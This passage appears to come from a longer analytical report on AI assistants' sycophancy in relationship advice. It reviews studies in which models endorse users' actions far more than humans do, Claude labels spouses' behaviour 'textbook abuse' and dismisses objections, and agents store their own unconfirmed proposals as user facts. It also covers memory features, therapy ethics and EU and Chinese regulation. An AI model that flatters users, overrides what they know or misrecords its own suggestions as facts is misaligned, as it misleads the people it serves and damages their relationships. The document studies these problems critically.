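Experiments can show more clearly what a reply does to its reader. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often AI models approve of what their users have done (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of people's actions. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

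Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where readers had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The readers had only the writer's account, so their verdicts could also be wrong, but in those cases the models approved of conduct that strangers had condemned after reading the same text.

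The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

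| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each number is the average rating of people who got approval minus that of people who got disapproval. Among participants who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason for the difference. Participants still rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to ask the same source again.

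A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues reported the first and third of these experiments, with 1,604 participants. The published version added the second, in which the effects were about the same whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply.

The effect was smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. Those results are still the most relevant to Dana, who is writing about her own life. But the study measured what people intended just after the conversation, not whether they later apologised. It also had no neutral group, because the researchers found that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. The one-point gap could therefore come from approval making people more certain, disapproval making them less certain, or both.

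### Echoing and replacing

An assistant can echo a user's interpretation by relying too heavily on what the user thinks, as when Dana writes that Sam is punishing her and the assistant agrees. It can also replace the user's interpretation with its own by relying too little on what the user knows, as when Dana writes that Sam probably fell asleep and the assistant insists that he is punishing her. Either mistake may leave Dana with a false belief about Sam.

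Most of the evidence is about echoing. In its summary of *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic stresses that users asked for the verdicts and scripts, and that Claude went along with them. But the study contains an example of replacing. In a group of conversations about marriages, Claude told users that their spouses' behaviour was "textbook abuse" and that it was "100% certain". When some users objected that Claude was missing the context, or said they had mixed feelings, it usually treated this as a sign that they were minimising the abuse.

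People in abusive relationships sometimes play down the abuse, so an objection doesn't prove that a partner is harmless. But it is a mistake to count both agreement and disagreement as evidence of abuse. Suppose an assistant puts the probability that Dana's partner is abusive at 0.5, and thinks she is equally likely to agree or object when it raises the possibility. If her agreement would raise the probability to 0.7, her objection has to lower it to 0.3, because the two results must average 0.5. If the assistant would go up to 0.7 either way, its added certainty doesn't come from her answer.

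In many conversations, an assistant both echoes the person's interpretation and imposes its own. When Dana asks "Is this manipulation?", she has suggested the word but hasn't decided whether it fits. An assistant that says yes echoes her suspicion but also settles a question she had left open.

Making an assistant less agreeable could reduce echoing but increase replacing. In the experiment on real conflicts, the disapproving chatbot also had only one side of the story, yet it told people they were in the wrong. Some of them may have been right, in which case it would have talked them into apologising for something that wasn't their fault.

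### How a label lasts

A label can outlast the conversation that produced it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have a memory feature, which saves information about a user for use in later conversations. If the assistant saves the note "Sam uses silence to manipulate Dana" after tonight's conversation, it may draw on that note months later, when Dana asks whether to invite Sam's parents for Christmas. The note doesn't record how little evidence there was for it.

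*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 volunteers, who had requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law. In 96% of cases, the user had not explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember anything. 52% of the memories contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

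A memory can be faithful to a conversation and still be false. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said, which they consider a sign of faithfulness. If Dana wrote in anger that Sam never listens, a note saying so would match her words exactly, even if Sam often does listen.

An assistant with memory can also save its own suggestion as a fact. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested what two personal AI agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored when they had proposed something and the user had never responded. The agents recorded between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals as confirmed information or as facts about the user. If Dana's assistant worked this way, it could suggest that Sam was punishing her, get no reply because she had gone to bed, and save the suggestion as something she had told it.

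Stored profiles can also make a model more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students and tested how five models gave personal advice with and without that background. Adding a memory profile increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all of them, by an average of 7 percentage points.

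Condensing conversations into memories may be part of the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used memory systems with models that received the earlier conversations themselves, and the memory systems led to more sycophancy. The test involved factual misconceptions, but the same could happen with relationships. A full transcript would include Dana's remark that Sam had been working late all week, which a one-line summary might leave out.

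ChatGPT users can review, change and delete its saved memories. Dana could therefore remove the note about Sam, but she would have to think to look for it, and if she had come to share the assistant's view, the note would look accurate to her. Sam has the best reason to object, but he can't see it. Deleting the note also wouldn't change what Dana now thinks of him.

Some notes are accurate when the system saves them but soon go out of date. One user of AI companions interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) preferred that the system not remember a passing mood, and thought a week was long enough if it had to remember one. A note that Dana is angry with Sam might be out of date in less than a week.

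### Don't friends and therapists do this too?

Dana's friends also tell her what they think of Sam, and a therapist might spend months helping her see him differently. People often understand their lives better because someone else suggested an interpretation, so it would be odd to object to an assistant just for having one. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. The question is whether an assistant's influence differs from a friend's in ways that make it riskier.

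The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give little reason to think that an assistant's words influence people more than a person's do. The same reply had about the same effect on participants' judgments whether they thought an AI or a person had written it. They trusted it more and rated it more highly when they thought it came from a person.

There is better evidence that assistants are more approving, but it compares them only with strangers. The human advice in Cheng and colleagues' study came from Reddit users and professional advice columnists, who have no friendship to protect. Dana's best friend might take her side at least as often as a chatbot would. A therapist might do so less often, but the study did not include therapists.

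A friend, a therapist and an assistant differ most clearly in what they can find out. A friend may have met Sam and noticed that he goes quiet with everyone when he is tired. A couples therapist hears from Sam directly. A therapist who sees only Dana hears the same one-sided account as the assistant, but has professional training and can compare what Dana says this week with what she said in the spring. An assistant with memory could make that comparison too, if what it had saved was accurate.

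Assistants are also available at midnight and don't get tired of the subject. Some conversations in *Who's in Charge?* contained more than 200 exchanges, more than most friends would tolerate. Long conversations give an assistant more chances to repeat a label, though they also give Dana more chances to correct one. No one has yet rated a similar sample of conversations between friends, so it is unclear whether 8% is a high rate of disempowerment potential for a conversation about relationships.

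## When should a system say what it has inferred?

A friend who suspects that Sam is punishing Dana has to decide whether to tell her. An assistant must make the same decision with less information. Psychotherapists have long disagreed about whether to share such interpretations, and the American psychologist Carl Rogers argued that a counsellor should leave interpretation to the client.

### The case for restraint

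In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) asks counsellors to create a warm atmosphere, let clients express any attitude they like, and reflect those attitudes back without approving or disapproving. He tells them not to interpret, advise, persuade, reassure or even ask questions. Rogers claims that most clients will then recognise feelings they had denied, choose new goals and start to act on them.

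One of Rogers's reasons is that clients know more about their inner lives than a therapist can. Left to themselves, they reach "far truer and more sensitive and accurate insights" than anyone could give them. Another reason is that a therapist who supplies the insights stays in charge. Rogers criticises a psychoanalytic textbook that aimed to free patients to develop their own capacities, yet told therapists to plan the treatment and give directives about daily life. He compares this to a mother who trusts her adolescent to make his own decisions as long as she approves of them. An assistant would do much the same if it told Dana the decision was hers and then explained what Sam's silence meant.

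Rogers's evidence came from case records and from research by a colleague, Snyder, who found that clients tended to move from releasing emotion to insight and then to positive choices. That sequence alone doesn't show that interpretation would have led to less insight. The argument also covers only what clients know about themselves. Dana may be the best authority on why the silence bothers her, but she can't find out by reflection whether Sam fell asleep. A ban on questions would also stop the assistant from asking what happened the next day, which could help her more than any interpretation.

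People also ask for interpretations. Rogers quotes a young minister, new to the method, who had trouble when a client didn't know what to do next and wanted a hint. If Dana asks directly what the assistant makes of Sam's silence, repeating her feelings back to her doesn't answer her question.

### When someone lacks a word for what is happening

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker's work offers a reason for a system to say what it has inferred. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she describes hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts makes it unfairly hard for some people to make sense of their own experience. The gap is unjust, rather than just unlucky, when it exists because people like them have had too little say in forming those concepts.

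One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor repeatedly molested her, and she became ill from the stress and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not explain why she had left and gave "personal" reasons, so the authorities turned her down. She later met other women with similar stories, and the group settled on the term "sexual harassment".

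Wood knew what the professor had done and how it made her feel. A counsellor following Rogers might have helped her explore her shame, but the concept came from comparing her experience with other people's. Fricker's example doesn't support telling people what their experiences mean, though, because the women worked out for themselves what theirs had in common and what to call it.

An invented case shows how the two arguments apply to an assistant. Ruth asks how to keep better track of her spending, because her spending makes her partner, Tom, angry. Her wages go into an account that only Tom can use. He gives her cash every week and checks the receipts. He also reads her messages, and she has stopped seeing her sister because he dislikes her. Ruth has concluded that she is bad with money.

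Following Rogers, the assistant might reply, "You feel that you keep letting him down." This reflects Ruth's attitude accurately without questioning her explanation. Over many sessions with a good therapist, she might realise that she is afraid of Tom. But she may write to the assistant only once, and exploring her feelings won't tell her that many other people have described the same combination of behaviours. The combination is called coercive control, and it has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. Keeping this from Ruth does little for her independence, because she can't consider an explanation she has never heard of. Unlike Wood, she lacks a concept that already exists, so the gap is much easier to fill.

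The assistant could still be wrong, since Ruth may have left out that she asked Tom to look after the money when she had gambling debts. But a one-sided account is better evidence about Ruth's situation than about Sam's reasons. Coercive control depends largely on things Ruth can observe, such as who can use the account and what happens when she asks for a bank card, whereas Dana can't observe whether Sam's motive is to punish her.

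The stakes differ too. Let *p* be the probability that a reading is right, *B* the benefit of mentioning it if it is right, and *C* the harm of mentioning it if it is wrong, both compared with saying nothing. Mentioning it is worthwhile on average if

*p* · *B* > (1 − *p*) · *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

With invented values, the threshold varies a great deal:

| What the assistant might do | *B* | *C* | Speak if *p* is above |
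|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Dana that Sam is punishing her | 2 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Mention punishment to Dana as one of several possibilities | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tell Ruth that what she describes may be coercive control | 10 | 2 | 0.17 |

If the probability that Sam is punishing Dana is 0.5, the assistant should not tell her that he is, but it can mention the possibility. For Ruth, even a fairly small probability is enough. The values of *B* and *C* are judgments, though, and can change with the circumstances. Tom reads Ruth's messages, so he might see a reply that mentions coercive control. Before using the term, the assistant should ask whether anyone else can read the conversation.

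The same reasoning applies to Dana's own feelings. She has said she isn't upset. Telling her that she is hurt would contradict the best evidence available and probably wouldn't help her. If she were about to send Sam a message ending the relationship, the assistant could ask whether she would still want to send it in the morning, without claiming to know how she feels.

### Offering a reading without settling the matter

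An assistant that decides to share an interpretation can state the evidence for it, present it as a hypothesis, give a rival explanation, and ask something that would help to tell them apart. If Dana has asked why Sam does this, it might reply:

> I can see why that came across as rude. You've told me that Sam read your message at nine, hadn't answered by midnight, and did the same after your last argument. He could be staying quiet to make a point, he might find it hard to talk when things are tense, or he may have fallen asleep tonight. I can't tell which. What happened the day after that argument? If you'd rather just complain about him for a bit, that's fine too.

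The second sentence lets Dana correct the facts before anyone draws conclusions from them. The assistant accepts that she found the silence rude without agreeing that Sam meant it that way, and it doesn't call her upset. The rival explanations give her more than one thing to look for when she thinks back over the relationship, but they may also affect her answer, as a leading question would. If she hasn't asked for an explanation, the assistant can save them until she has replied.

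Tentative wording is not enough, since Dana may remember only the explanation she already favoured. How the assistant uses her answer matters more than how often it writes "could". If she replies that Sam apologised over breakfast, punishment becomes a less likely explanation, and the assistant should tell her so rather than repeat the same list of possibilities.

A rival explanation can mislead as well. If the assistant told Ruth that Tom might be controlling her or might just be careful with money, and gave both the same weight, it would make the harmless explanation look more likely than it is. Being careful with money doesn't explain why he reads her messages. A more serious rival is that the couple agreed on the arrangement and either of them could end it. Once it had checked that she could talk privately, the assistant could say:

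> You've said that you can't use the account your wages go into, that Tom checks your receipts and messages, and that you no longer see your sister. Controlling a partner's money and contacts like this is often called coercive control. I've only heard a little about your life, so I don't know whether that fits. Some couples do agree that one person will handle the money. What happens if you tell Tom you'd like your own card?

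Ruth can answer this from experience. If she says Tom would order a card without objecting, the arrangement looks more like something they agreed on. If she says she would never dare to ask, the assistant has a much stronger reason to tell her about services for people in controlling relationships.

### Can training help?

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to train Claude to be less sycophantic about relationships. The researchers randomly sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier then picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Relationships accounted for 12% of these, behind health (27%) and careers (26%).

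Another classifier labelled conversations as sycophantic or not, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The rate was 9% overall and 25% for conversations about relationships. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. Relationships made up 12% of all conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09). Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

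Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when users push back, especially when it has heard only one side.

However, the extra pushback explains little of the high rate for relationships. If pushback raised the rate from 9% to 18% on every topic, 6 percentage points more pushback would add only about half a point (0.06 × 9), but the relationship rate was 16 points above the overall rate. Either pushback has a far stronger effect in these conversations or something else about them, such as the one-sided accounts, matters more.

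Anthropic created synthetic training scenarios about relationships based on the ways people had pushed back. In some, the user criticises Claude's first assessment or supplies a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well the replies followed the constitution.

The researchers tested the new model on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave it part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. Models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, which makes it harder to change course. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The test doesn't show that the everyday rate fell from 25% to 12.5%, because it used only conversations that had already gone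 wrong.

The study also can't show that the scenarios caused the improvement. Much else changes between models, and Anthropic had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the scenarios for comparison. Sycophancy also fell on other topics. Anthropic interprets this as the training carrying over, but some other change could also have made the new model less sycophantic in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and people checked only a small part of it.

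### Why less sycophancy may not mean better interpretation

Even if the training did reduce sycophancy, Claude might not have become any better at working out what is happening in a relationship. A sycophancy score depends on how a reply treats the user's view, not on whether the reply interprets the relationship correctly. If 100 users blame their partners for a quarrel and 60 of them are right, a model that agrees with everyone is right 60 times. A model that disagrees with half of them at random is right about 50 times, in 30 of the 60 cases where the user is right and 20 of the 40 where the user is wrong, so it makes more mistakes even though it agrees with users half as often.

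A model could also lower its score by not giving definite answers. That would suit Dana better than Ruth, who needs to be told that there may be a name for her situation.

Training a model to resist pressure could make things worse for Ruth. If an assistant began by telling her that many couples pool their money, she might object and describe the receipts, the messages and her sister. The assistant could treat this as a lot of one-sided detail, but it is also the evidence that should change its answer. The graders would have to distinguish new information from mere insistence.

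In a more encouraging example from Anthropic, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but, drawing on the user's own words, pointed out that they had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This is a single conversation that Anthropic chose to report. The company notes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance.

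### What the law requires

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The article doesn't mention biometric data, which describes a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or gait. However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from such data, to keep it consistent with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could interpret the article more broadly.

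The Commission interprets the ban as covering emotions inferred from how someone types, but not from the text itself. Its guidelines give the example of software that judges the tone of an article, but the same reasoning would apply to Dana's emails at work. Her employer could analyse her words for signs of anger without breaking this rule, but not the rhythm of her keystrokes. Data protection law might still prevent both kinds of analysis. The ban stops a call centre from tracking anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers'. The medical exception is narrow and doesn't allow systems that detect burnout or depression among staff.

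Emotion recognition systems that fall outside the ban still count as high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, those who deploy them have also had to inform the people exposed to them. Under the Commission's separate guidelines on transparency (European Commission, 2026), this notice must disclose that the system is operating, no later than the first exposure, but need not give the reasons for using it. A person could therefore learn that software is analysing their face without learning what emotion it has inferred.

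China's rules depend on the type of service. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, the Measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and offer continuing emotional interaction, including through text. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

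Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reported that platforms must detect emotional distress. The text is more limited than that suggests. Article 13 requires providers to identify promptly the safety risks that users face, but the duties that concern emotions and dependence begin when a provider discovers a problem:

- **Extreme mood swings:** the provider must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
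- **Clear signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life or health:** the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same applies to a major financial loss.
- **Signs of excessive dependence or addiction:** under Article 18, the provider must remind the user prominently, for example in a pop-up, that an AI service is generating the replies.

*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) discusses an earlier draft of China's rules, which would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence. The final text has no such general duty, but providers still can't ignore either one entirely. They must be able to warn users about excessive dependence, and their safety assessments must cover how they identify users in extreme situations.

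The Measures also prohibit pleasing users so much that it makes them emotionally dependent and damages their real relationships. This comes closer to the problem of sycophancy than the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition do. The two sets of rules would treat Dana quite differently from one situation to another:

| Situation | EU rules on emotion recognition | Chinese Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dana types one message to a general assistant | Do not apply | Probably do not apply |
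| She types to a companion app for three hours every night | Do not apply | Require a reminder every two hours, and another if the provider finds signs of dependence |
| A companion app infers anger from her voice | Treat the app as high-risk and require the deployer to inform her | Apply as they do to typed messages |
| Her employer infers anger from her voice | Ban this, except for medical or safety reasons | Probably do not apply |

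None of these rules settles whether an assistant should tell Dana that Sam may be punishing her, or tell Ruth that her situation may have a name. For Ruth, the Chinese requirement that providers contact someone could be dangerous. If Tom were her emergency contact and she wrote that she was about to kill herself, the provider would have to alert Tom, who reads her messages and controls her money.
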